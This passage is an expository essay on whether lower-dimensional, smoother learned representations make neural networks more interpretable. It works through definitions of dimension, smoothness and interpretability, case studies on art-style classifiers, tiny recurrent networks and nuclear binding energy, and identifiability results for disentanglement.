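# Does a lower-dimensional, smoother learned representation make a model more interpretable?

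## What do "low-dimensional", "smooth" and "interpretable" mean?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by computing long lists of numbers. Training adjusts the program's internal settings until the outputs are good, but nobody chooses what the numbers in those lists stand for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Interpretability research tries to find out what models have learned and how they work.

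A common assumption is that the numbers in a learned representation are easier to understand when they vary in only a few independent ways, and gradually rather than in jumps. Whether this is true depends on which meanings of "few", "gradually" and "understand" are used, because a network can satisfy one meaning of a word but not another.

### Activations, layers and latent spaces

Most networks consist of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the one before, combines them using weights fixed in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. A list of 100 numbers is a vector, or a point in a space with 100 axes, where distances, angles and straight lines work as they do in three dimensions. The vector of a layer's activations is the network's representation of the input at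 that layer. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) uses five language models that each have 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer for every word or word fragment.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer, called the bottleneck. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022) describes it as two functions. An encoder g turns the input x into a short vector h = g(x), and a decoder f turns h back into an approximate copy, f(h). Training lowers the reconstruction error, typically the average squared difference between the input and the copy. Without a bottleneck or some other restriction, the network could copy the input unchanged and learn nothing useful.

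Michelucci's example uses images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers each. With 16 numbers in the middle layer the copies are imperfect but almost all legible. With 64 they are much better, and with 8 some digits come back as different ones, a 4 as a 9 for instance. The space in which the 16-number vectors lie is the latent space. The training objective rewards a good copy and nothing else, so none of the 16 numbers has to correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as the slant of the pen stroke. (A sparse autoencoder usually has a middle layer wider than its input, with only a few units active at a time.)

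### Ambient, linear and intrinsic dimension

The ambient dimension of a representation is the number of entries in the vector: 784 for the pixels, 16 for the bottleneck, and 4,096 for the language models. It doesn't measure how much of the available space the data occupy, which researchers often assume is very little. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) list among their working assumptions that data concentrate near regions of much smaller dimension than the space around them. Such a region is usually called a manifold, which can be a curve, a surface, or a higher-dimensional equivalent.

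Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to count the directions that data fill. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the principal components, and the linear dimension is the number of them needed to keep a chosen share of the total variance. The share is a convention, and Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, give 80% as a common threshold in neuroscience. Where no share appears below, it is 95%. An autoencoder's latent space plays the same role as PCA's reduced space, as *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) points out, except that an autoencoder with nonlinear layers can follow curves in the data.

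Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent quantities that one needs to locate a point on the manifold, however the manifold bends. A circle shows how far the three counts can differ. Take two perpendicular directions u and v in a 100-dimensional space, each of length 1, and consider the points

x(θ) = cos θ · u + sin θ · v

as the angle θ runs from 0° to 360°. The ambient dimension is 100. If u and v do not line up with the axes, all 100 coordinates will generally change as θ changes, and a printout of them would look like 100 busy quantities. PCA finds that the points lie in a flat plane. One component keeps 50% of the variance and two keep all of it, so the linear dimension is 2. But the angle alone says where on the circle a point is, which makes the intrinsic dimension 1. *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives the intuition: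 from any point on a circle there are only two ways to move, clockwise and counterclockwise.

Bending the circle out of its plane raises the linear dimension without changing the intrinsic dimension. In an extreme case, a point's coordinates are the cosine and sine of its angle and of every whole multiple up to 50 times the angle, all with equal amplitude. Each of the 100 coordinates then holds 1% of the variance, so PCA needs 95 directions to capture 95% of it, although the angle alone still locates every point. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (2018) notes that linear dimension can in principle be as large as ambient dimension.

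Linear dimension is an upper bound on intrinsic dimension when PCA keeps all the variance. When PCA keeps only 95%, the linear dimension can be lower than the intrinsic dimension, because it can leave out a real quantity that varies little. For example, points scattered over a strip a metre long and a centimetre wide have intrinsic dimension 2, but the long direction holds more than 99.9% of the variance, so the linear dimension is 1. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) nevertheless treats linear dimension as an upper bound.

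Jazayeri and Ostojic use "embedding dimension" to mean linear dimension, while Cheng and colleagues use it to mean ambient dimension. The intrinsic dimension of a circle is easy to see, but researchers have to estimate it for real data, often from distances between neighbouring points, and the estimate depends on the scale at which they look.

The angle describes a point on the circle with a single number, but 359° and 0° are neighbours on the circle and far apart as numbers. Any single coordinate that covers the whole circle must jump somewhere, so the description with the fewest numbers is not the smoothest.

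### Four things that people call smooth

*A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (Rosca et al., 2020) calls neural network smoothness a "broad, vague, catch all term". The term refers to at least four different properties.

One is a property of the map from input to representation: similar inputs should land close together. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number K for which

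‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

holds for every pair of inputs, where ‖ ‖ stands for length. If K is 3, no two inputs end up more than three times as far apart as they began. A low K is not a virtue in itself. A map that sends every input to the same point has K = 0 and is useless, which is why some researchers also impose a lower limit on how far the map may shrink distances. The constant also depends on how one measures distance. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change it a great deal pixel by pixel and hardly at all to a viewer. For text, where no word is a tiny step away from another, one has to measure distances between vectors that stand for the words.

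The map from representation to output can also be smooth or abrupt. In an autoencoder this map is the decoder; in other networks it is all the remaining layers. If it is smooth, a small change to the activations makes only a small change to the output. The same formula applies, and multiplying the constants of the two maps gives an upper limit on the constant of the whole network. The network can still be much smoother than one of its maps. If the first map multiplies everything by 1,000 and the next divides by 1,000, the network's constant is 1, but the representation in the middle is very sensitive to the input. Rosca and colleagues similarly argue that, in classifiers that should report their own uncertainty, a smooth final stage does not make up for sharp features in the layers before it.

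"Smooth" can also describe change over time, as a video plays or a text unfolds. The measure is then the length of each step vₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁ between successive representations. Bengio and colleagues list this slowness separately from the smoothness of a map, and the two can differ. A film that cuts from a beach to an office can produce a large step even in a network whose maps are very smooth, because the input itself jumps.

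Last, a path through activation space can be free of sharp bends. The measure is the angle between one step and the next,

cₜ = arccos( vₜ · vₜ₊₁ / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖) ),

which Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, average over a whole video. A path that shuffles back and forth in tiny steps changes slowly and turns by 180° every time. One that advances in long strides along a line never turns at all. Even a constant speed does not guarantee a straight path, as Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, remark. The angle also depends on how densely one samples. Someone who walks round the circle in 360 equal steps turns by 1° each time, and someone who takes it in four steps turns by 90°.

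The path can run through layers instead of time. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) also measures how much the path of a single word bends from layer to layer. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) assumes that the representations of successive sentences in a piece of reasoning lie on a smooth, differentiable curve. This assumption is weak on its own because such a curve can be drawn through any finite list of points, so the information is in the lengths of the steps between points and the angles between those steps.

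### Three things that people call interpretable

Lipton (2016) wrote in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretability refers to more than one concept," and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) criticizes the fact that people still treat it as a single property. Lipton distinguished between models that a person can step through from start to finish in reasonable time and models whose parts each have an intuitive meaning. For learned representations, three meanings of interpretability matter most.

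In one sense, a representation is interpretable if a person can name or use its coordinates. If someone moves one of the 16 numbers in the digit autoencoder up and down, decodes the result each time, and sees the digit lean left and right, they will call that number "slant". If every coordinate tracks one underlying factor of the data in this way, the representation is disentangled. People can also learn to use a coordinate they have no word for. Interpretability in this sense depends partly on the person.

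A researcher may be able to read a variable from a larger network's activations with a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen property from them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a network that judges the sentiment of a text, and a probe that predicts each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the network's activations. The researcher leaves the network unchanged, collects activations together with the right answers, fits the probe on some of them and tests it on others. The simplest probe is linear, which means its prediction is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant.

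A powerful probe may succeed by memorising, so researchers also train it on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. Belinkov stresses that because the probe is trained separately from the network, its success shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. A probe can also work without anyone understanding any individual coordinate.

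Finally, someone may be able to describe the computation well enough to predict what the network will do. Barez and colleagues call such a description a circuit when it identifies the parts of the network that produce a behaviour and shows how information flows between them. A wrong account can match the network on every ordinary input, so a stricter test is a causal intervention, in which the researcher changes some activations in the middle of a run and checks whether the output changes as the account predicts. For example, the researcher can delete the component of the activations h along a direction w by replacing h with h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w. If the output stays the same, the network may still use the deleted information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

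*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) presents a formal version of this standard called causal abstraction, under which an algorithm describes a network when interventions on the algorithm correspond to interventions on the network. An explanation could meet this standard and still be as large as the network, so *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that an interpretation should be much smaller than what it explains. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a definition by Ayonrinde and Jaburi that also requires a step-by-step causal chain and predictions that could turn out false.

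### One plane, several answers

An invented example shows how one of these meanings can apply without another. A network is meant to flag parcels over 2 kg from photographs of them on a scale. One of its layers holds two numbers, a = w + d and b = w − d, where w is the weight in kilograms and d is the dimness of the room from 0 to 10. The builders do not know these formulas. In the training photographs, all the heavy parcels happened to be in a dim back room, and the rest of the network flags a parcel whenever a − b is more than 10.

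The builders cannot name a. It rises with heavier parcels and also with darker rooms. A linear probe nevertheless reads the weight perfectly, as half of a + b, and a builder who stopped there might conclude that the network goes by weight. Interventions show otherwise. For a 1 kg parcel at dimness 4, a is 5 and b is −3. The difference is 8 and there is no flag. If the builder edits the two numbers so that they encode 3 kg, they become 7 and −1, the difference is still 8, and there is still no flag. If the edit raises the dimness to 6 instead, they become 7 and −5, and the flag goes up. The rule "flag when a − b is more than 10" predicts all of this, and one can state it without a name for either number. (It covers only the stretch from this layer to the output. How pixels become a and b is another matter.)

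Suppose instead that the layer holds w and d themselves, but the boundary between flagged and unflagged parcels now winds across the plane in hundreds of irregular turns. Both coordinates are easy to name, and no probe is needed to recover them, but no short description will predict whether a 1.9 kg parcel at dusk is flagged. The two layers contain the same flat sheet of points, apart from rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, so every count of dimensions is the same for both.

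The table sets out what each kind of simplicity could contribute to each kind of interpretability, and where it falls short by definition.

| Kind of simplicity | Naming the coordinates | Reading a variable with a probe | Predicting the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low linear dimension | Fewer axes to inspect, but variance picks them, not meaning | Fewer weights to fit; a faint variable may be lost | Fewer directions to edit; no account of the steps |
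| Low intrinsic dimension | Few quantities to look for; no axis need match one | A linear probe may fail if the manifold is curved | Limits how many quantities vary, not how the network combines them |
| Smooth map from input | Similar inputs sit together, so people can compare neighbours | Suits variables that change gradually with the input | Limits how far a change of input moves the activations |
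| Smooth map to output | Turning one dial has a gradual effect | No direct bearing | Small edits have small effects, in no particular direction |
| Slow change over time | Easier to match a coordinate with events | Favours variables that change slowly | Limits the size of the next step, not its cause |
| Few sharp bends | A stretch of the path has one direction to describe | Nearby steps point the same way | Easier to extrapolate the path; the process behind it stays open |

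## Why expect a compact representation to be easier to understand?

People can keep only a few things in mind at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the number at about seven, and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) cites him for the idea that explanations of a model should stay within some such limit. A representation with five coordinates might fit within it, but the 4,096 activations in one layer of a language model do not.

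*The Latent Space Hypothesis* (2025) applies the argument to medicine. Even if a representation with 256 dimensions predicts how a disease will progress, and someone has worked out what every dimension means, doctors might not have time to weigh 256 factors before making a decision. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) postulates a "cognitive window" for theories that a program has learned as sets of logical rules. Such a theory helps people only if they could learn the rules by a limited search and can apply them without exceeding their working memory.

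However, the items in Miller's limit can be chunks, so they don't correspond exactly to dimensions. The nine letters CIAFBINSA become three items for anyone who spots the American agencies in them. Similarly, ten coordinates that together describe a familiar face may take a person little effort to remember, while one coordinate that mixes slant, size and stroke width may take a paragraph to describe. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) concludes from experiments on recall that working memory acts as a compression algorithm, because people remember a series better when they can find structure in it. This is probably the most fundamental reason to link compactness with understanding, but it applies only when the person can find the structure. A later section covers the controlled tests on people needed to determine how few dimensions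 are few enough.

### Small enough to draw

A representation with two or three dimensions can be plotted on a page, so readers don't have to hold it in mind. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, argues that an intuitive grasp of a model depends on seeing it, which usually means no more than three dimensions. Offert also considers this a drawback. If the model has 100 dimensions and the plot has two, whoever chose the method for reducing them has already interpreted the model before the viewer sees the plot.

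One way round this is to give the model two dimensions from the start. Martinez and Williams (2026), in *Quasi Monte Carlo methods enable extremely low-dimensional deep generative models*, start from variational autoencoders, in which the encoder outputs a range of likely latent vectors instead of a single one. These typically have 32 to 128 latent dimensions, and researchers then flatten the latent space with a second method in order to plot it. Martinez and Williams drop the encoder. They spread m points z₁, …, zₘ evenly over a square, decode all of them, and adjust the decoder to raise

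p(x) ≈ (1/m) · Σⱼ p(x | zⱼ),

the average probability that the decoded points give to a real data item x. For one analysis they used 6,724 points, as many as a grid of 82 by 82. An equally fine grid in ten dimensions would need more than 10¹⁹.

That arithmetic is a good argument for using two dimensions, whatever the training method. A person can decode the whole latent square, look at the results, and measure how abruptly the output changes at each point. But two dimensions capture less detail. On handwritten digits, faces, birdsong and gerbil calls, the new models beat variational autoencoders that also had two dimensions, but variational autoencoders with more dimensions often beat the new models, especially on faces.

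### What compression throws away

If data lie near a manifold of few dimensions, as Bengio and colleagues assume, most of the numbers in a large vector are redundant, and a compact representation loses little. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) compares this to science, which also turns large bodies of measurements into theories with few variables. A network that has found a compact representation may have found something like a theory. The hope is that compression removes noise and accidental detail and leaves the few quantities that produce the data.

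Tan, Liu and Lin (2026) give the most explicit recent statement of this hope in *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that networks are hard to interpret largely because excess parameters obscure the minimal structure that a prediction needs. They place a square matrix B in front of an ordinary network g, so that the prediction for an input vector x is g(Bx). Each row of B defines a learned weighted sum of the input variables, and each column holds the weights of one variable. During training, a penalty pushes whole rows and columns to zero. Zeroing a row lowers the dimension of the representation, and zeroing a column removes an input variable.

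In simulations where the data really did depend on five quantities, the method found between four and five on average in most conditions. On real data the minimum was sometimes small and sometimes not:

| Prediction task | Inputs | Average dimension found |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on a blog post | 280 | 11 |
| Memory-test score from gene activity | 192 | 138 |
| Handwritten digit | 784 | 332 |
| Item of clothing | 784 | 461 |

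The method predicted better than an ordinary network in all four tasks, which is good evidence that it removes useless structure. But 138 quantities are far more than Miller's seven. To show that the results are interpretable, Tan and colleagues present maps of the pixels that distinguish a 5 from a 6 and a list of 64 genes, several of which other research has linked to Alzheimer's disease. Fourteen of the 64 have p-values above 0.05 in the paper's own test. The maps and the list show which inputs matter, but neither requires understanding the 332 or 138 learned quantities. Those quantities also aren't unique. Mixing the rows of B and letting g undo the mixing gives the same predictions, so Tan and colleagues have to fix a convention before they can derive their tests of single inputs.

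The word "sufficient" in their title means sufficient for prediction, which doesn't guarantee that compression keeps causes. In the parcel example, a compression that kept the dimness of the room and discarded the weight could have predicted the training labels well. Another objection is that neural representations typically span all their dimensions, so methods that keep only the leading directions miss much of the structure (*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, 2026).

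### Twenty styles of painting

In *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine*, Elgammal, Mazzone and colleagues (2018) compressed working networks to make them more interpretable, and reported enough numbers to check whether it worked. They trained image classifiers to sort 76,921 paintings into 20 styles, from Early Renaissance to Pop Art. The main networks were AlexNet, VGGNet and ResNet, in order of increasing depth. The most accurate versions were fine-tuned, meaning that they were first trained on photographs of objects and then trained further on paintings.

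Elgammal and colleagues gave a plausible reason for narrowing their networks. A layer with 4,096 activations has so much room that a network can separate 20 styles without placing a Baroque painting near the Renaissance painting it resembles. With less room, similar paintings should end up close together whatever their style. So after training each network, they inserted two more layers, with 1,024 and 512 activations, before the final classification and trained the network further. Networks that had the extra layers from the start were typically less accurate.

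They then measured the linear dimension of the last layer before classification, using 1,485 paintings from a smaller collection of important Western art. The table gives their results for the fine-tuned networks before and after the change. The last three columns are absolute values of correlations, from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one).

| Network | Components for 95% of variance | Accuracy | Date (angle) | Planar or recessional (1st component) | Linear or painterly (2nd component) |
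|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 201 → 9 | 58.2% → 58.3% | 0.69 after | 0.49 after | 0.36 after |
| VGGNet | 55 → 7 | 60.1% → 62.8% | 0.57 after | 0.37 after | 0.26 after |
| ResNet | 491 → 6 | 63.7% → 60.2% | 0.77 after | 0.53 after | 0.48 after |

Adding the layers raised the share of variance held by ResNet's first two components from 18% to 74%. Accuracy stayed the same in AlexNet, rose in VGGNet, and fell by 3.5 percentage points in ResNet, although Elgammal and colleagues write that the added layers did not affect it.

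The cause of the drop in dimension is less clear. The new last layer has 512 activations, more than enough to hold AlexNet's 201 components. A classifier with 20 classes can use at most 19 directions of its last layer to tell the classes apart, so the original AlexNet and ResNet carried a great deal of variation that did not affect the classification. The additional training removed most of it, and the extra depth may have contributed as much as the narrowness of the new layers. The natural control would have been to add two full-width layers, but Elgammal and colleagues added the same two narrow layers to every network they modified.

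They also conclude that the small number of factors is a property of art history itself, because it recurs across networks and collections. But in their own comparison, the number depended heavily on the network. AlexNet needed 201 components in one version and 9 in the other, for the same paintings and with almost the same accuracy.

The results on dates are more impressive. The networks received no dates and no hint that one style came before another. Yet when Elgammal and colleagues plotted the first two components of AlexNet, the paintings formed a ring that ran clockwise from the Renaissance at the bottom through the Baroque to Impressionism at the top, then through Cubism to abstract art, next to the Renaissance. The angle around the ring had a correlation of 0.69 with the date, though this figure depends on where the angle is measured from. A nonlinear method, which arranges paintings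 according to their nearest neighbours, gave a single coordinate whose correlation with the date was 0.71 for AlexNet and 0.81 for ResNet.

Elgammal and colleagues interpreted the components by comparing them with five pairs of concepts that the art historian Heinrich Wölfflin used to describe the change from Renaissance to Baroque art. One pair contrasts planar paintings, which arrange figures in flat layers, with recessional ones, which lead the eye into depth. Another contrasts linear paintings, which have firm outlines, with painterly ones, in which shapes merge into one another. Art historians rated 1,000 paintings from 1 to 5 on each pair. In all five of the reduced networks, including two trained from scratch, the first component correlated most with the planar or recessional rating and the second with the linear or painterly rating, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

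The correlations are modest. At the highest, 0.53, a linear fit on ResNet's first component accounts for 28% of the variation in the ratings. For VGGNet the figure is 13%. Noise in the historians' ratings would lower these numbers, so the true match may be better. Still, a person who named the axis "planar or recessional" would often misjudge where a painting falls on it. Elgammal and colleagues offer a second name for AlexNet's first component, figurative or non-figurative art. In every network, one of the first five components had almost no linear correlation with any of Wölfflin's concepts. In AlexNet's nonlinear arrangement, such a dimension separates Impressionism from Post-Impressionism, a distinction that art historians care about but Wölfflin's five pairs do not capture.

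These results do not establish the paper's claim that narrowing made the representation "smoother" and more interpretable. The correlations with dates and concepts cover only the networks with the added layers, so we cannot tell whether the original AlexNet, with its 201 components, matched Wölfflin's concepts worse, equally well or better. The paper's before-and-after comparisons cover only the number of components, the variance in the first two, and the accuracy. Its claim of greater interpretability therefore assumes that fewer components are easier to interpret, which is the point at issue. "Smoother" refers to the gradual change of date across the plots, but the paper gives no value from before the narrowing, and it does not measure how far a small change in a painting moves its representation. (Smooth InfoMax, a later training method, makes smoothness an explicit goal.) The historians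 rated paintings, but no one was asked to use the components to explain or predict what a network did.

### Networks with one to four units

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, offer much better evidence for compactness, because they could plot their networks' entire hidden state. The hidden state is a vector holding everything a recurrent network carries from one step to the next, and the network updates it at each step from its previous value and the new input. In one task, a monkey repeatedly chose between two options and was rewarded for some of its choices. Occasionally, the better option became the worse one without warning. Ji-An and colleagues fitted a separate network to each animal's data to predict its next choice from its earlier choices and their outcomes.

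On every animal dataset, the networks predicted choices better than the more than 30 established models of learning they were compared with. Very small networks were enough. Two units worked best for the monkeys, and four for mice on a harder task. But even a network with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in the classical models, so it can update its small state more flexibly than they can.

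With one unit, the state is equivalent to a single quantity,

L = log( P(A) / P(B) ),

where P(A) and P(B) are the predicted probabilities of choosing each option. L is 0 when the animal is indifferent, and an L of 2 means that it will pick A about 88% of the time. Only four things can happen on a trial, since the animal picks A or B and either gets a reward or does not. Ji-An and colleagues plotted the change in L against L itself for each of the four. Those four curves describe the network's behaviour completely.

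They also make it easy to compare the network with older theories. One classical model estimates which option is currently better. In this model, a missing reward after choosing A has the same effect as a reward after choosing B, so the two curves coincide. Another model keeps a running value for the options. Its curves differ, and unrewarded trials move the preference towards indifference. The network fitted to one of the monkeys looked more like the second model. The network's curves also bent in ways that none of the classical models reproduced, which suggests that how much the monkey learned from an outcome depended on how strong its preference already was.

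A network with two units gives a plane with arrows on it, and this is where Ji-An and colleagues found something that they could test. After an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option did not fade towards zero, as in the usual models of forgetting. It drifted towards the value of the other option:

Q(chosen) ← Q(chosen) + α · ( Q(other) − Q(chosen) ),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed. They added this rule to a classical model, which then beat versions with ordinary forgetting and nearly matched the network. This is interpretability in the most demanding of the three senses.

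Small size made the plots possible, but other things helped make them readable. There were few inputs, and their meanings were known. Ji-An and colleagues chose a type of recurrent network whose hidden state is its entire memory, whereas some other types have a second store that the plots would have missed. In the two-unit network they plotted, they tied each unit to one of the two options at the output, so the axes had a meaning by construction. Without that tie, the units could have been as hard to name as the coordinates a and b in the parcel example. They could also compare the curves with decades of learning models, and they checked the patterns they found with further tests.

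The method is harder to apply to human choices. The tasks were more complex, and networks with 5 to 20 units predicted best. Twenty dimensions cannot be plotted directly, so Ji-An and colleagues interpreted networks with three or four units, which they summarised with linear regressions. These smaller networks beat classical models with the same number of variables, but they predicted people's choices less well than the larger networks.

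### A helix in a wide network

The nuclear-physics networks of Kitouni and colleagues are not small at all. Their layers are 2,048 activations wide, and the compact structure lies inside them. The task is to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from the number of protons, Z, and the number of neutrons, N. The most important property is the binding energy, the energy needed to break a nucleus apart. Physicists have had a good approximate formula for it since 1935:

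E = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + δ,

where A = N + Z, the a's are constants fitted to data, and δ depends on whether Z and N are even or odd.

The network stores a learned vector for each possible value of Z and N. When Kitouni and colleagues projected the vectors for N onto their first three principal components, the points lay along a helix in order of N. To test whether the network used this shape, they fitted an ideal helix to the vectors, changed one of its parameters at a time, and ran the altered vectors through the rest of the network. Stretching the helix along its axis raised the predictions by a roughly constant amount per particle, as a larger a₁ would. Widening it sharpened the arcs that the predictions trace as N or Z changes, which they say likely correspond to the (N − Z)² term.

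They looked for the formula's terms in the last layer before the output by computing which term each principal component resembled most. The first component matched a₁A. The fifth had a staircase pattern that the formula lacks but that a later theory, the nuclear shell model, predicts. The seventh flipped between even and odd numbers, like δ. It contributes little to the output, so a researcher who kept only the few largest components would have discarded a real physical effect.

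Here too, much of the interpretability came from factors other than low dimension. The inputs are two whole numbers. The output is a weighted sum of the last layer's components, so their contributions add up. Most importantly, physicists had already named the terms, and the search for matches required a list of them. Kitouni and colleagues would like to use the method in fields that have no theory yet, where no known terms would be available to help interpret a helix. They acknowledge that an interpretable model may not exist there.

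The helix also depends partly on how the network is trained. Kitouni and colleagues normally penalise large weights. Without this penalty, a network with roughly comparable accuracy arranged the numbers along a continuous curve that was not a helix. They also refer to a full description of the algorithm in their conclusion, but write in their appendix that the full picture is not yet completely clear.

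In that appendix, Kitouni and colleagues took two components of the last layer, searched for short formulas that reproduce them, and combined these into a new formula for the binding energy. Its typical error is about 4,600 kiloelectronvolts, against 8,000 for the standard formula on the same data. Although the new formula, which includes the sine of 0.25 − 0.13N + 0.2Z, fits on one line, they judge it less interpretable than the standard one, which dates from 1935 and whose terms have physical explanations such as the repulsion between protons.

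## Can low dimension and smoothness guarantee understandable coordinates?

Tan and colleagues needed a convention before they could test single inputs, because mixing the rows of their matrix B left every prediction unchanged. Almost any learned representation can be changed in a similar way without affecting the outputs. Let z be a vector of latent coordinates, f the decoder that turns it into an output, and T a smooth map with a smooth inverse. Replacing z with T(z), and f with a decoder that first undoes T, leaves every output unchanged. The intrinsic dimension also stays the same, because T and its inverse are both smooth. But T can mix all the coordinates, so low dimension and smoothness, even together, cannot guarantee coordinates that a person could name.

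### A rotation and a swirl

Suppose that drawings of a pen stroke vary in two ways, slant s₁ and thickness s₂, both measured relative to the average. The two are independent, and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability density of a pair is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) · exp( −(s₁² + s₂²)/2 ),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. The cloud of points is round, so it looks the same after a rotation by 45°:

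z₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2, z₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

The rotation preserves every distance, so it and its inverse both have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The new coordinates are again independent standard Gaussians. But increasing z₂ makes the stroke both more slanted and thicker, and each new coordinate has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each factor. An autoencoder that learned z would match one that learned s in dimension, smoothness, reconstruction error and the distribution of its latent vectors.

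We get a worse mixture if we rotate each point by an angle in radians equal to its squared distance from the origin. Points near the origin hardly move, while (1, 0) turns by 1 radian, about 57°, and (2, 0) by 4 radians, about 229°.

| Slant and thickness | After the 45° rotation | After the swirl |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.54, 0.84) |
| (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) | (−1.31, −1.51) |
| (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−0.84, 0.54) |

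This swirl is smooth, and turning each point back by the angle it moved undoes it. Each thin ring of points rotates in place, so no region becomes more crowded, and the new coordinates are still independent standard Gaussians. But they are almost impossible to name, since a steady change in one property can move a coordinate up and down. If thickness stays at its average while slant increases steadily from 0 to 2, the first coordinate rises to 0.64, falls to −1.79 and starts to rise again.

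After the rotation, a linear probe recovers slant perfectly, just as it recovered weight in the parcel example. After the swirl, the best linear probe accounts for only 4% of the variance in slant, although a nonlinear probe that reverses the swirl recovers all of it.

The swirl isn't very smooth. At a distance of 2 from the origin, it stretches some small gaps about eightfold, so a penalty on steep maps would discourage it. But no such penalty can discourage the 45° rotation, because it doesn't stretch anything.

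### Why the data cannot settle it

Round clouds are a special case. If slant and thickness were instead spread evenly over a square, a 45° rotation would stand the square on its corner, and the new coordinates would no longer be independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this. It assumes that the data x come from independent hidden factors s through some mixing function, x = f(s), and tries to unmix them. If f is linear and at most one factor is Gaussian, the factors are identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the data determines them except for their order and scale.

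With nonlinear mixing, this guarantee disappears. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if nothing limits the mixing function, there are always infinitely many solutions. Their result concerns data points that are independent draws, with no order in time. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace the idea to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. For any two variables x₁ and x₂, define

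g(a, b) = P(x₂ < b | x₁ = a).

If x₁ is a person's height and x₂ their weight, g is their weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so they are independent of height. Height and this percentile together determine a person's height and weight, as do weight and the height percentile among people of the same weight, which are also independent. The first coordinate could even be the sum of height in centimetres and weight in kilograms, with the weight percentile among people with the same sum as the second. Independence gives no reason to prefer one of these descriptions over another.

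The swirl also works for factors that aren't Gaussian. In *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) describe a version for factors spread evenly over a square or cube, which they credit to Hyvärinen and Pajunen. It rotates points around a centre by an angle that depends on their distance from it and fades to zero before the edge. The points remain evenly spread, and those near the boundary don't move.

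Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a theorem aimed directly at disentanglement. It assumes at least two independent factors whose joint distribution has a density. There are then infinitely many invertible maps f that keep the distribution of the factors but mix all of them, so that

∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0

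for every i and j at almost every point u. In other words, a small change to any one factor changes every new coordinate.

The proof turns any set of independent factors into the round cloud above by replacing each factor's value with the Gaussian value at the same percentile. It then rotates or reflects the cloud in a way that mixes all the axes, and reverses the conversion. For example, if two factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have values 0.84 and 0.50, the matching Gaussian values are about 1 and 0. A 45° rotation turns these into 0.71 and 0.71, and converting back gives 0.76 and 0.76. The new factors are still independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both of the old ones.

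A learning method that receives only images cannot determine whether s or f(s) produced them. A representation that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other. But the theorem covers arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that it ignores the structure real data may have, and that some models may naturally learn the unmixed solution. The theorem shows that an equally good mixed description exists, but how often training produces one is an empirical question.

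### More than 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues studied this question with six methods, each a variational autoencoder with an extra term meant to encourage disentanglement. They used seven image datasets with known factors, such as an object's shape and position. Every model had ten latent coordinates. For each method and dataset, they tried six strengths of the extra term and 50 random seeds, which fix the random choices in training.

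On average, the choice of method accounted for only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together accounted for 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. A lucky run with a bad setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. Reconstruction error and other measures that need no labels did not reliably identify the good runs. Settings chosen for scoring well on a different dataset and a different measure of disentanglement did at least as well as randomly chosen settings in 54.9% of trials.

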